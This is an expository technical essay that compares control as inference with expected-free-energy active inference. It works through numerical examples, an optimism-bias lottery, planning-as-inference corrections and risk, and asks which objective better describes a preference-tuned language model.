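# Control as Inference and Expected Free Energy: How the Two Objectives Differ and Which Better Describes a Preference-Tuned Language Model

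## The two objectives and the question about language models

A user tells a software assistant to send the budget report to Sam, but the address book lists two people named Sam. The assistant can guess which one the user means and send the report at once, or it can ask first. Guessing saves the user a step if the guess is right, but sends the report to the wrong person if it isn't.

Control as inference and active inference are two mathematical theories of how an agent, meaning anything that acts on what it observes, should make choices like this. Both treat choosing an action as probabilistic inference, in which the agent uses a model of the world and a description of good outcomes to work out which actions are probable. Control as inference adds a yes/no "optimality" variable to the model. The probability of "yes" rises with reward, and the agent infers its actions by assuming the answer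 is yes. Active inference scores each course of action by its expected free energy, which favors both reaching preferred outcomes and gaining information. The two theories rank the options alike when nothing in the problem is random or hidden. In the request about Sam, the assistant is missing a fact and any guess could be wrong, so the theories can disagree.

Language models now handle many such requests, and their developers tune them towards replies that people prefer. It is hard to tell which of the two objectives better describes a tuned model's choices, partly because the two theories share much of their mathematics.

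### The decision problem

Some notation first, with the two Sams as the example.

- x is the state: the facts that matter, visible or not. Here, which Sam the user means and who has the report.
- y is an observation: whatever reaches the agent. Here, the words of the request and, if the assistant asks, the reply.
- u is an action: send to Sam Lee, send to Sam Ortiz, or ask.
- θ stands for parameters: lasting features of the world that the agent may not know. Here, how often this user writes to each Sam.
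- R is the reward: a number that scores an outcome. Suppose that a misdirected report costs 3, a question costs 0.5, and nothing else counts.

When the agent can see the state at every step, the problem is a Markov decision process. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026) defines one by its states and actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function and a number of steps. Solving it means finding the way of acting that earns the highest total reward on average. The assistant has a harder, partially observed decision problem, because it sees only y and must infer the user's meaning, x. Robots also rarely know their surroundings exactly, and Verma and Rao (2006), in *Planning and Acting in Uncertain Environments using Probabilistic Inference*, noted that efficient methods for fully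 observed problems do not carry over easily to partially observed ones.

An agent in this position needs a generative model, a joint probability distribution over everything in the list except the reward. For a future of several steps it usually has this form:

p(y, x, u, θ) = p(θ) p(x₀) ∏ₜ p(xₜ | xₜ₋₁, uₜ, θ) p(yₜ | xₜ, θ) p(uₜ)

The factors cover, in order, the parameters, the starting state, how each action changes the state, what the agent sees in each state, and which actions are available. Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*, give a more everyday example, in which a farmer whose model links soil quality, fertiliser and crop yield can infer soil quality from the harvest.

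A belief, written q, is the agent's current probability distribution over the things it cannot see. Suppose the user writes to Lee and Ortiz equally often, and mentions the budget in 28% of messages meant for Lee and 12% of those meant for Ortiz. The joint probability that a message is meant for Lee and mentions the budget is then 0.14, and for Ortiz it is 0.06. By Bayes' rule, dividing each by their sum, 0.20, gives a belief of 70% Lee and 30% Ortiz when a message mentions the budget.

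Both theories compare beliefs using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D(q‖p) = Σ q log(q/p), which is zero when the two distributions match and grows as q puts weight where p puts little. The divergence of the 70/30 belief from the 50/50 starting point is 0.082 in natural-log units. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.087, because the divergence is not symmetric.

Exact updating is trivial with two Sams and hopeless with an astronomical number of possible states. Variational inference turns it into a search for the belief with the lowest variational free energy:

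F[q] = Σₓ q(x) log( q(x) / p(x, y) )

This is a KL divergence whose second argument is unnormalised (0.14 and 0.06 do not add up to one), which is useful in practice because the agent never has to compute the sum. F equals the divergence of q from the exact posterior, minus log p(y) (Gershman, 2019, *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?*). The 70/30 belief has the minimum free energy, 1.61, which equals −log p(y) and measures how surprising the observation was. A 50/50 belief has a free energy of 1.70, and the excess is the divergence of 0.087 from before. Minimising F over every possible q is Bayesian inference. Practical systems restrict the search to simpler distributions and accept some error.

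### Plans and policies

A plan is a sequence of actions fixed in advance, while a policy chooses each action based on what has happened so far. The difference is easy to miss in the algebra, but it determines whether asking a question has any value, because only a policy can use the answer to choose later actions.

The plan "ask, then send to Lee" loses 0.5 in reward for the question and still misdirects the report 30% of the time, so its expected reward is −0.5 − 0.9 = −1.4. Sending to Lee without asking has an expected reward of −0.9, so asking seems only to lower the reward. But if the user always answers clearly, the policy "ask, then send to whichever Sam the user names" has an expected reward of −0.5, the best of the three. An agent that compares only plans will undervalue questions, because the actions in a plan can't depend on the answer.

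The word "policy" can mean different things in the two literatures, which makes their claims harder to compare. Nuijten and colleagues define a policy as a distribution over actions given the state. When the state is hidden, the policy has to depend on observations or beliefs instead. Much of the active inference literature uses the word for a plan, so its claims about policies can be claims about plans. For example, *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) explains "policy" as "action sequence", and *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) has "combinations of actions; i.e., policies".

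### From reward to probability

A model made of probabilities has no place for a reward, so both theories convert one into the other. An outcome's probability under the agent's preferences is proportional to the exponential of its reward:

p̂(x) ∝ exp(R(x))

The distribution p̂ is the preference prior. For the two Sams it comes out as follows.

| Outcome | R | exp(R) | p̂ | p̂ with rewards doubled |
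|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right Sam, no question | 0 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Right Sam, after a question | −0.5 | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Wrong Sam, no question | −3 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.002 |
| Wrong Sam, after a question | −3.5 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.001 |

The exponential is the natural choice because rewards add up over time while probabilities multiply, and exp turns sums into products. Each extra unit of reward makes an outcome about 2.7 times as probable under the preferences. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change p̂, because normalising removes it, so the logarithm of p̂ recovers the reward only up to an additive constant.

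The numbers mean different things in each theory. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, treats the exp(R) column as the probability that the optimality variable is "yes" at that step, so a misdirected report is "optimal" with probability 0.05. Rewards above zero would give probabilities above one, but if the reward has an upper limit, the designer can subtract the maximum first. Levine also describes a temperature, α, which divides the reward before the exponential. The last column of the table shows α = 0.5. As α shrinks towards zero, the solution approaches ordinary reward maximisation.

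Active inference uses the normalised p̂ column as a prior over outcomes, often over observations instead of states. The textbook survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that this prior has the same exponential link to reward as in control as inference. The two frameworks differ in the role preferences play in the inference. According to *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021), active inference encodes goals through priors, while control as inference encodes them through conditioning.

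Gershman questions whether the probability of an outcome should have anything to do with how good it is. Someone born into poverty, for example, is very likely to go without basic goods, which is plainly bad. Defenders of the theory reply that evolution has built organisms to expect the states in which their ancestors survived. Gershman leaves open whether that is reasonable and argues only that if the modeller may choose the probabilities to match the utilities, the scheme is Bayesian decision theory in another notation. That seems right, and it makes treating preferences as probabilities harmless for an engineered agent, whose designer picks p̂ freely, though for a brain it remains an empirical claim.

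### Where the theories came from

Control as inference grew out of optimal control and machine learning. Levine traces it to Rudolf Kalman, whose 1960 work showed that an algorithm for estimating hidden states also solves control problems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. *Planning by Probabilistic Inference* (Attias, 2003) treated actions as hidden variables and computed their probabilities given that the agent reaches its goal within a set number of steps. In *Probabilistic Inference for Solving Discrete and Continuous State Markov Decision Processes*, Toussaint and Storkey (2006) objected that this number has to be fixed arbitrarily, and that the most probable action sequence does not in general maximise expected reward. They built a model whose likelihood is proportional to expected reward, so that fitting the model solves the decision problem exactly. *Linearly-solvable Markov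 decision problems* (Todorov, 2006) studied agents that incur a KL penalty for pushing the world off its uncontrolled course, and found that an exponential transformation makes the central equation of optimal control linear. *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem* (Kappen, Gómez and Opper, 2009) wrote the solution for this class of problems as the uncontrolled dynamics multiplied by the exponential of the negative cost, then normalised. Brian Ziebart worked on the inverse problem of inferring what people value from what they do. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) modelled drivers' route preferences, and *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) extended the method to settings that reveal information step by step. Levine's tutorial combined this work into the version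 with optimality variables that most later work cites.

Expected free energy comes from theories of the brain. Gottwald and Braun begin its history with the Helmholtz machine of 1995, a neural network by Peter Dayan, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues that learned to perceive by minimising variational free energy. The neuroscientist Karl Friston applied the idea to responses in the cortex in 2005 and then widened it into the free energy principle, which Gershman summarises as the claim that the brain seeks to minimise surprise. The biological motive is homeostasis. An animal must keep its blood sugar, for example, within a narrow range, so it should act to bring about the observations that its model treats as normal. The free energy is "expected" because the agent has to average over the future observations it predicts. In *Active inference and epistemic value*, Friston, Rigoli and colleagues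 (2015) started from the premise that agents choose actions to minimise this quantity. They split its negative into extrinsic value, which is expected utility, and epistemic value, which is expected information gain. Expected free energy is usually written G and minimised, though some papers flip the sign and maximise it. In *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020) describe G as the quantity that every active inference agent must minimise through action.

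### What this has to do with language models

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. Given the request about Sam, it assigns probabilities to possible continuations of the document, such as a reply, a second request or an email signature. A preference-conditioned language model is a text predictor that its developers have shifted towards outputs people prefer. Typically they collect human judgements of replies, fit a reward to them, and train the model to raise that reward while penalising it for moving away from the base model. This is KL-regularised reinforcement learning, and its ideal solution has the same exponentiated-reward form as the preference prior.

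The decision problem applies fairly easily to a language model. The observations are the text of the conversation so far, the actions are the words the model produces, and the hidden state is what the user means. The language model need not contain anything that resembles x or q, though. Gershman likewise treats the claim about brains as only that they compute "as if" they had an internal model. A finding that one objective describes a language model better is, at least initially, a finding about behaviour, that the model acts as if it were optimizing that objective.

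The theories differ in two ways. One is whether the agent plans as if chance will turn out in its favour. Plain conditioning, the simplest form of control as inference, does this because it infers the environment's random events along with the actions. In the assistant's case, this biases the choice towards guessing. Versions with a planning correction remove the bias.

The other is whether the agent seeks information. G contains an explicit term for it and the reward in control as inference does not, but whether the model asks questions is not enough to tell the two apart. With the numbers above, an agent that cares only about reward will ask, because asking has an expected reward of −0.5 and guessing −0.9. Gershman notes that in sequential problems a preference for information arises on its own, as a means to later reward. Suppose instead that asking a question reduces reward by 1. The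 reward maximiser now guesses, while an agent that also values the answer for its own sake may still ask. Clarifying questions are evidence for an information term only when asking reduces reward by more than the answer is worth to the task.

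## Planning by conditioning on success, and correcting its optimism

Conditioning on success gives sensible answers when every action has one certain result, and it is a standard reinforcement learning method under another name. When results depend partly on chance, it leads the agent to accept bad gambles.

The derivation is simplest when the agent observes the state and knows the true transition probabilities. Uncertainty about the model raises separate problems.

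### The procedure

Let x′ be the state that follows when the agent takes action u in state x, and let the reward R(x, u) be at most zero. Levine proceeds in this order.

1. Add the optimality variable O at each step, with p(O = yes | x, u) = exp(R(x, u)).
2. Condition on "yes" at every step. The probability of a trajectory, meaning a whole sequence of states and actions, becomes proportional to p(x₀) ∏ₜ p(xₜ | xₜ₋₁, uₜ) × exp(total reward).
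3. Pass messages backward from the last step. The message β(x, u) is the probability that every remaining step is a "yes" if the agent is in x and does u. At the last step it is exp(R(x, u)). Before that, β(x, u) = exp(R(x, u)) Σ p(x′ | x, u) β(x′), where the sum runs over next states and β(x′) is the sum of β(x′, u′) over the actions available there.
4. Take logarithms: Q(x, u) = log β(x, u) and V(x) = log β(x) = log Σ exp(Q(x, u)), summing over actions.
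5. Read off the action distribution: p(u | x, all yes) = β(x, u) / β(x) = exp(Q(x, u) − V(x)).

Engineers use the same backward pass on hidden Markov models, where real observations carry information about unseen states. Here the "observations" are a string of yeses that we assume without having observed them. Earlier steps drop out of the last formula because, once the agent is in x, how it got there doesn't affect what it should do next.

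The sums in steps 3 and 4 leave out a constant because the procedure starts from a uniform prior over actions. The procedure can also handle a non-uniform prior if its logarithm is added to the reward. The optimality variable is a convenience too. Levine notes that multiplying the model by exp(R) at each step gives the same answers and allows positive rewards.

Q and V are reinforcement learning's names for the value of an action and the value of a state, but V here is a soft maximum of the Q values. With two actions worth −1 and −2, V is log(e⁻¹ + e⁻²), or about −0.69, and the agent picks the better action 73% of the time. If the actions are worth −10 and −20, V is almost exactly −10 and the agent almost always picks the better one.

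### When nothing is random

If each action has only one possible result, the average over next states in step 3 has a single term, and taking logarithms gives Q(x, u) = R(x, u) + V(x′). This is the Bellman equation, the central recursion of reinforcement learning, in which the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the value of the state it leads to.

It remains to find what this policy maximises. Conditioning has given every possible trajectory a weight of exp(total reward), and every impossible one a weight of zero. A policy π also produces a distribution over trajectories, and the divergence between the two is

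D(π's trajectories ‖ posterior) = −E_π[ Σₜ ( R − log π(u | x) ) ] + constant

The average of −log π is the policy's entropy, which measures how spread out its choices are. So the policy closest to the posterior maximises expected reward plus entropy, which is the objective of entropy-regularised (or maximum entropy) reinforcement learning. With deterministic dynamics, the policy from step 5 maximises this objective exactly.

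The two-action example confirms this. The 73/27 policy has an average reward of −1.27 and an entropy of 0.58, which add up to V = −0.69. Always picking the better action gives a reward of −1 and no entropy, so its total is lower. Dividing the reward by the temperature α gives the same policy as multiplying the entropy term by α, so a small α makes the entropy bonus negligible.

### The lottery

Now let the results be random. In logarithms, step 3 becomes

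Q(x, u) = R(x, u) + log E[exp(V(x′))]

where ordinary reinforcement learning has E[V(x′)]. The logarithm of an average exponential is never below the plain average, and one very good outcome can dominate it.

A safe action gives a reward of −1, and a risky action gives 0 or −10, each with probability 0.5. The agent chooses once, with equal prior probability on each action. The message for the safe action is e⁻¹ = 0.368, and the message for the risky action is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × e⁻¹⁰ = 0.50002. Dividing each message by their sum gives the probability of each action. Plain conditioning therefore picks the risky action 58% of the time, though it loses 5 on average and the safe action loses 1.

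Conditioning on success also changes the agent's belief about the coin. Given that it took the risk and succeeded, the probability of the bad result is about 1 in 22,000. Averaged over both actions, the agent expects a reward of −0.42, but its actual average is −3.30, which is worse than the −3.00 it would average by choosing an action at random.

This is the optimism bias, and an identity explains it. For any reward R and any distribution p over outcomes,

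log E_p[exp(R)] = max over q of { E_q[R] − D(q‖p) }

To prove this, let Z = E_p[exp(R)] and define the tilted distribution q\*(x) = p(x) exp(R(x)) / Z. Substituting R = log(q\*/p) + log Z into the bracket gives log Z − D(q‖q\*). A divergence is never negative, so the bracket reaches its maximum, log Z, when q = q\*.

Plain conditioning computes the left side. On the right side, the agent may replace the true odds p with any odds q, with a penalty equal to the divergence between them. In the lottery, the true coin gives an expected reward of −5 and no penalty. A coin that comes up good 90% of the time has an expected reward of −1 and a penalty of 0.37, for a total of −1.37. At 99% the total is −0.74. The best choice is a coin that almost never fails, with a total of −0.69. Nearly all of that is the penalty for making a fifty-fifty event certain, which is log 2. The lottery therefore beats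 the safe action, which scores −1. Levine similarly describes the procedure as letting the agent control the dynamics as well as its actions, with a penalty for departing from the true dynamics.

The identity, known as the Donsker–Varadhan formula, can also make a planner cautious. In *InFlow* (2026), a study of how to run seasonal energy storage, the quantity in the exponent is a cost, so changing the probabilities gives a penalised worst case. *A variational formula for risk-sensitive reward* (2015) extends the formula to decisions that go on indefinitely. In that setting, the long-run growth rate of exponentiated reward equals the best average reward available to someone who can also change the transition probabilities, minus the divergence that this change introduces.

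Making the lottery's bad result worse has almost no effect on the agent's choice. With −1,000 in place of −10, the agent still takes the risk 58% of the time, because e⁻¹⁰ was already close to zero. The choice depends mainly on the probability of the good result. An agent using plain conditioning prefers the risky action once that probability passes 37%, while an agent that maximises average reward would do so only above 90% when the bad result is −10.

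The assistant with two Sams is in the same position, since it can no more control which Sam the user meant than it can control a coin flip. Suppose "ask, then send to the Sam the user names" counts as one option. An assistant that uses plain conditioning then sends the report straight to Lee 43% of the time, asks 37% of the time, and sends it straight to Ortiz 20% of the time. Because it assumes that sending to Lee works out, it puts the probability that the user meant Lee at 98%, while the evidence supports 70%.

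Lowering the temperature does not correct the optimism. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the backup with a temperature τ as R + τ log E[exp(V/τ)], which overweights unlikely good transitions. In the lottery, a lower temperature takes the agent further from reward maximisation. Plain conditioning takes the risky action 99.99% of the time at a temperature of 0.1 and 43% of the time at a temperature of 10, but at 10 the agent is choosing almost at random.

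The bias can also be negligible. *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (Tolpin, 2026) gives an example with two actions that each pay 1 with some probability and 0 otherwise. Plain conditioning weights an action by the average of exp(reward), while entropy-regularised reinforcement learning weights it by exp(average reward). If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the first method picks the better action 68.5% of the time and the second 69.0%. The size of the distortion depends on how much the possible rewards differ relative to the temperature, so someone who tests plain conditioning only on problems where that difference is small could easily miss it.

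*Efficient Stochastic Optimal Control through Approximate Bayesian Input Inference* (2021) describes control as inference as inherently risk-seeking and argues that this helps an agent explore. That seems right for an agent that is still learning how the world works, because trying actions it overrates will correct its estimates. The argument doesn't apply to the lottery, where the agent already knows the odds and learns nothing by losing 10. A sequence model that continues records of success may also pick up this optimistic bias from lucky examples, even without an explicit planner.

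### Holding the dynamics fixed

Levine's correction lets the agent infer its actions and nothing else. Among all distributions over trajectories, it considers only those of the form

q(trajectory) = p(x₀) ∏ₜ p(xₜ | xₜ₋₁, uₜ) π(uₜ | xₜ₋₁)

The starting state and the transitions have their true probabilities, and only the policy π can vary. Minimising the divergence from the posterior within this restricted family is a case of structured variational inference. The true dynamics now appear on both sides of the divergence and cancel. What remains is expected reward plus entropy, exactly as in the deterministic case, except that the expectation runs over real chance. The backup becomes

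Q(x, u) = R(x, u) + E[V(x′)]

In the lottery, Q is −1 for the safe action and −5 for the risky one, and the agent still takes the risk 1.8% of the time because of the entropy term. Asking is now the assistant's most probable choice at 53%, followed by sending to Lee at 36% and sending to Ortiz at 11%.

The corrected solution is worse as inference. With the uniform prior counted, the log probability of success in the lottery is −0.83, and the restricted family can reach at most −1.67. In most applications of variational inference, researchers try to shrink such a gap. Here, closing it would make the agent adopt the exact posterior's false belief about the coin. The restriction is easy to drop by accident. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) points out that under a looser and quite common factorisation, which doesn't tie the believed dynamics to the model's predictions, those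 dynamics tilt towards states of high value.

Holding the dynamics fixed removes the optimism, but it doesn't make the agent a pure reward maximiser. In another of Tolpin's examples, an agent can either end a task at once for a reward of 1 or take an action that gives no reward and, with probability ρ, returns it to the same choice. The second action can't increase the agent's total reward. But an entropy-regularised agent gets an entropy bonus each time it chooses, which makes returning to the choice valuable. If ρ is 0.9, solving Tolpin's equation for the value of the state shows that the agent takes the unrewarded action with probability of about 78% on each visit.

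Tolpin proposes putting the probabilities on whole policies, giving each a weight of exp(expected return). This averages over chance before taking the exponential, so the lottery again gets 1.8%, and the useless policy in the waiting example gets 27% whatever ρ is. The drawback is that the method must search over complete policies, and there are usually far more of these than states and actions.

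### Planning as its own kind of inference

The other correction comes from *What type of inference is planning?* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues, 2024), which points out that papers on "planning as inference" use "inference" to mean different things. Some compute marginals, summing over every trajectory. Some look for the single most probable trajectory, which is MAP (maximum a posteriori) inference. Others use marginal MAP, which finds the fixed sequence of actions with the largest total weight after summing over random outcomes. The paper shows that all of these solve the same optimisation problem with different entropy terms, and that planning needs its own entropy term.

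Each method searches for the distribution q over trajectories that maximises

(1/λ) { E_q[ log p(x₀) + Σₜ ( log p(x′ | x, u) + λR ) ] + entropy term }

λ is a positive number that sets the agent's attitude to risk, H is entropy, and N is the number of actions. The last column gives the lottery's value under each method when λ = 1.

| Type of inference | What it evaluates | Entropy term | Lottery |
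|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | All action sequences added together | H(x₀) + Σ H(x′, u given x) | −0.14 |
| Planning | The best policy | H(x₀) + Σ H(x′ given x, u) | −0.69 |
| Marginal MAP | The best fixed plan | H(x₀) + Σ [H(x′, u given x) − H(u)] | −0.69 |
| MAP | The single best trajectory | 0 | −0.69 |
| Marginal, uniform action prior | The average over action sequences | H(x₀) + Σ [H(x′, u given x) − log N] | −0.83 |

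Given the current state x, the joint entropy of the next state and the action u is the entropy of the next state given the action plus the entropy of the action. Marginal inference therefore differs from planning inference only by adding the entropy of the agent's own choices, H(u given x), to its objective. Marginal MAP adds this term too but also subtracts H(u), so relative to planning inference it has a penalty equal to the mutual information between state and action. This penalty is zero only if the agent's actions don't depend on the state. Marginal MAP therefore scores fixed sequences of actions, while planning inference scores policies, which can choose actions based on the state.

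Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues proved that the values always come in this order:

{MAP, marginal with uniform prior} ≤ marginal MAP ≤ planning ≤ marginal

Either MAP or marginal inference with a uniform prior can give the larger value, depending on the problem. If the dynamics are deterministic and the agent knows the starting state, MAP, marginal MAP and planning all coincide, because the best policy is then a fixed sequence of actions. This explains how the older methods could work well on puzzles without chance. Marginal MAP gives the closest lower bound on the planning value, but solving it is NP-hard even for simple chains, whereas planning inference can be solved exactly on an ordinary Markov decision process.

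The new entropy term does not cure the optimism by itself. In the table, planning inference values the lottery at −0.69, which is the value of the risky action, and it picks that action every time. With λ = 1 it maximises log E[exp(R)], the same quantity that misled plain conditioning. The rest of the correction comes from λ. Rearranged, the planning objective is

E_q[R] − (1/λ) × (divergence of the believed dynamics from the true ones)

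The factor 1/λ is thus the weight of the penalty for assuming better luck than the true dynamics provide. As λ falls towards zero, this weight becomes infinite, so the believed dynamics have to match the true ones and the problem becomes a linear program that maximizes expected reward. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues call this limit risk-neutral and positive values of λ risk-seeking.

Their appendix adds an entropy bonus with its own weight α, so one can vary the penalty for assuming good luck without changing how random the policy is. The lottery example then gives the following results.

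| λ | Value of the risky action | Chance of taking it, α = 1 | Choice with no entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.69 | 58% | Risky |
| 0.5 | −1.37 | 41% | Safe |
| 0.1 | −3.80 | 6% | Safe |
| Approaching 0 | −5.00 | 2% | Safe |

With α = 1, the top row is plain conditioning and the bottom row is Levine's correction. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues prove both matches in general. Plain conditioning is the special case in which α = 1/λ, so an agent that lowers its temperature to become more decisive also reduces the penalty for assuming good luck, which is why doing so made the lottery problem worse.

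Ito and Kashima (2024), in *Risk-Sensitive Control as Inference with Rényi Divergence*, derived nearly the same scale in a different way. They replaced the KL divergence in Levine's variational problem with Rényi divergence, a family that includes KL, and showed that its parameter η controls the agent's attitude to risk. Positive values give cautious policies, negative values give risk-seeking ones, and zero gives Levine's corrected objective. Plain conditioning is the limit as η falls to −1, which answers the previously open question of what plain conditioning optimises when dynamics are random. For α = 1, η equals −λ, but η also covers cautious agents, which λ > 0 does not.

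Ito and Kashima also give an approximation that explains the word "risk". For small gambles, the exponential objective is roughly the average cost plus η/2 times its variance, so an agent with a negative η favors variance. The lottery is too large a gamble for this approximation, which at η = −1 gives the risky action a value of +7.5 even though no reward exceeds zero.

The action-entropy term also appears in active inference. In *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026) express the change from marginal to planning inference by adding the policy's entropy at each step to the variational free energy. They call this term the planning correction and describe it as turning the objective into expected reward. However, the objective equals expected reward only if the believed dynamics also match the true ones. With the entropy term alone at λ = 1,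 the agent can still tilt the dynamics at the ordinary penalty, and in the lottery it would always take the risky action. A full planning correction therefore needs both the entropy term and a way to keep the believed dynamics equal to the true ones, either by Levine's constraint or by letting λ go to zero.

### How much randomness it takes

Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues conclude that the older types of inference suit planning only when the environment has little randomness. They measure randomness by normalised entropy, which is 0 when every action has only one possible result and 1 when all results are equally probable.

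The experiments use problems whose state has many parts, such as a network of machines that can each be up or down. The number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of parts, so exact planning becomes impractical. For these problems the paper introduces value belief propagation, an approximate algorithm for planning inference that passes messages between the parts. When the state has only one part, the algorithm reduces to exact value iteration, the textbook method for solving a Markov decision process.

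The first experiment used 5,000 small problems, each with four time steps and a single reward at the end, at controlled levels of randomness. The problems were small enough to compute the right answer and the exact result of each type of inference. At high randomness, value belief propagation estimated the achievable reward better than every other type of inference and chose better next actions, even though it is approximate and some of the others were exact. At low randomness, exact MAP and marginal MAP did better. The theory predicts this because these methods agree with planning when nothing is random, so only the approximation error separates them from value belief propagation.

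The second experiment isolates the difference between plans and policies. An agent has seven time steps to finish at a goal location, and it can turn a knob. With the knob at its highest setting, the agent can jump to any location with certainty, but the right jump depends on where it is. Turning the knob down makes the agent more likely to land on the goal whichever jump it chooses. Finishing at the goal is worth 1 with the knob at its highest setting and 0.33 otherwise.

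Value belief propagation leaves the knob alone, waits, and jumps at the last moment, earning a reward of 1. An idealised marginal MAP planner earns 0.33, and a perfect MAP planner averages about 0.13. The marginal MAP planner can re-plan at every step, but each time it evaluates only fixed sequences of actions. Its plans therefore don't account for the agent's ability to respond to its location later, and it spends the first five moves turning the knob down. Planning with fixed sequences underestimates what the agent will be able to do, which is nearly the opposite of plain conditioning's error of overestimating how much luck will help.

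The third experiment used six domains from a 2011 planning competition, with ten problems in each, 40 steps per episode and 30 simulated runs per problem. In four domains, the normalised entropy was below 0.05, and the planning methods were competitive with the best alternatives, including SOGBOFA-LC, a marginal MAP planner whose family of methods took second place in the 2018 competition. In the other two, Game of Life and SysAdmin, the entropy averaged 0.18 and 0.23, and the planning methods clearly outperformed SOGBOFA-LC.

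These results support the claim about randomness, but mostly at the extremes of what the paper could test. The competition problems are realistic in size but only mildly random, the highly random problems are tiny, and the knob task was built to expose one weakness. None of the three shows how often an optimistic planner would fail in practice. In the grid worlds that Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues tested, adding the policy-entropy term alone brought only modest gains.

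## Scoring plans by expected free energy

Active inference keeps an agent's predictions separate from its preferences. The agent uses the probabilities in its model to predict what a plan would lead to, then compares that prediction with what it would like to observe. Wanting an outcome does not change how probable the agent thinks it is, so this method avoids the optimism of plain conditioning. But expected free energy includes an odd bonus for outcomes the agent cannot predict. Researchers also dispute whether it follows from the free energy principle.

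### From forecast to score

*A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (van Oostrum, Langer and Ay, 2024) gives a compact version of the calculation. The agent starts with a belief about the current state and a list of possible plans. For each plan u, it goes through these steps.

1. Predict the states. Pass the current belief through the transition probabilities for the plan's actions, which gives q(x | u) for each future step.
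2. Predict the observations, by averaging p(y | x) over those states. This gives q(y | u).
3. Compute the risk, D(q(y | u) ‖ p̂(y)), which is the divergence of the predicted observations from the preference prior.
4. Add the ambiguity, which is the entropy of p(y | x) averaged over the predicted states.
5. Subtract the novelty, which is the information the agent expects to gain about the parameters θ.
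6. Add up the results for all the steps of the plan. The total is the plan's expected free energy, G(u).

The agent then draws a plan with probability proportional to exp(−G(u)), a rule called the softmax. It carries out only the plan's first action, updates its belief on what it observes, and scores all the remaining plans again. For a single step, the score is

G(u) = D( q(y | u) ‖ p̂(y) ) + E[ H( p(y | x) ) ] − novelty

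Van Oostrum and colleagues treat the model as known while the agent plans, so they leave out step 5. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* includes it, along with a further information gain about which of several candidate models is correct. Some versions also add a term for habit, which makes familiar plans more probable regardless of their scores.

The number of possible plans grows quickly with their length. With four actions and ten steps there are about a million, so practical programs search only some of them.

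### The lottery again

We take the observation in the lottery to be the reward itself, which is −1 for the safe action and either 0 or −10, with equal probability, for the risky one. The preference prior then assigns 73.1% to 0, 26.9% to −1 and 0.003% to −10. The agent sees the result clearly and knows the odds, so ambiguity and novelty are zero.

| | Safe | Risky |
|---|---|---|
| Expected log preference | −1.31 | −5.31 |
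| Entropy of the predicted outcomes | 0 | 0.69 |
| Risk, and so G | 1.31 | 4.62 |
| Probability of choosing it | 96.5% | 3.5% |

Risk is the negative of the expected log preference, minus the entropy of the predicted outcomes. The expected log preference is the expected reward minus a constant of 0.31, which has no effect on the choice. With this term alone, the agent would choose the risky action 1.8% of the time, the same rate as under Levine's correction. The risky action's outcome is a coin flip, with entropy log 2, and subtracting log 2 from the action's score doubles the odds of choosing it.

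So a plan's score depends on how closely its outcomes match a distribution, as well as on how much reward it gets. A plan that guaranteed the best outcome, 0, would have a G of 0.31. A plan that gave 0 73.1% of the time and −1 nearly all the rest of the time would have a lower average reward but a better G, almost exactly zero.

Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *Understanding the Origin of Information-Seeking Exploration in Probabilistic Objectives for Control*, distinguish an "evidence objective", which maximises the expected log preference, from a "divergence objective", which minimises the risk. In their simulation, the desired distribution had two peaks, centred on 1 and 4. Optimising the evidence objective concentrated the predicted outcomes in one sharp peak, while optimising the divergence objective reproduced both peaks almost perfectly. They suggest that this could explain probability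 matching, which has long puzzled psychologists. When one option pays out 90% of the time and another pays out 10% of the time, people often pick the worse option about 10% of the time. In a stable task this loses money. They argue that the extra exploration may make up for the loss when the environment keeps changing, which is plausible, but their simulation does not test it.

The two objectives coincide when the preference prior has one very sharp peak. Lowering the temperature sharpens the peak, and at a temperature of 0.1 the agent almost never takes the lottery's risk, whereas plain conditioning takes it 99.99% of the time. G also reflects the full size of the loss. If the bad result is −1,000 instead of −10, G for the risky action rises from 4.62 to about 500, whereas plain conditioning's choice hardly changed.

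### The same score as preference plus information

Risk plus ambiguity is one of two common ways to write G. The other one has an explicit term for information, and getting from one to the other takes three lines. Leaving novelty aside,

risk + ambiguity
= E[ log q(y | u) − log p̂(y) ] − E[ log p(y | x) ]
= −E[ log p̂(y) ] − E[ log( p(y | x) / q(y | u) ) ]
= −E[ log p̂(y) ] − E[ log( q(x | y, u) / q(x | u) ) ]

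The last line uses Bayes' rule. The factor by which knowing the state raises the probability of an observation equals the factor by which seeing the observation raises the probability of the state. The final expectation is the average divergence of the agent's belief after the observation from its belief before it, which is the expected information gain. So

G(u) = −(expected log preference) − (expected information gain about states) − novelty

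*Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (2026) labels the three terms extrinsic value, salience and novelty.

Ambiguity and information gain are easy to confuse. Suppose the assistant with two Sams is 70% sure the user means Lee, and asks which one. If the reply is always right, the expected information gain is 0.61, which is all of the assistant's initial uncertainty. If the user names the wrong Sam 10% of the time, the gain falls to 0.32 and the ambiguity rises from 0 to 0.33. The entropy of the predicted replies is similar in both cases (0.61 and 0.64), but in the second case about half of it comes from the user's errors.

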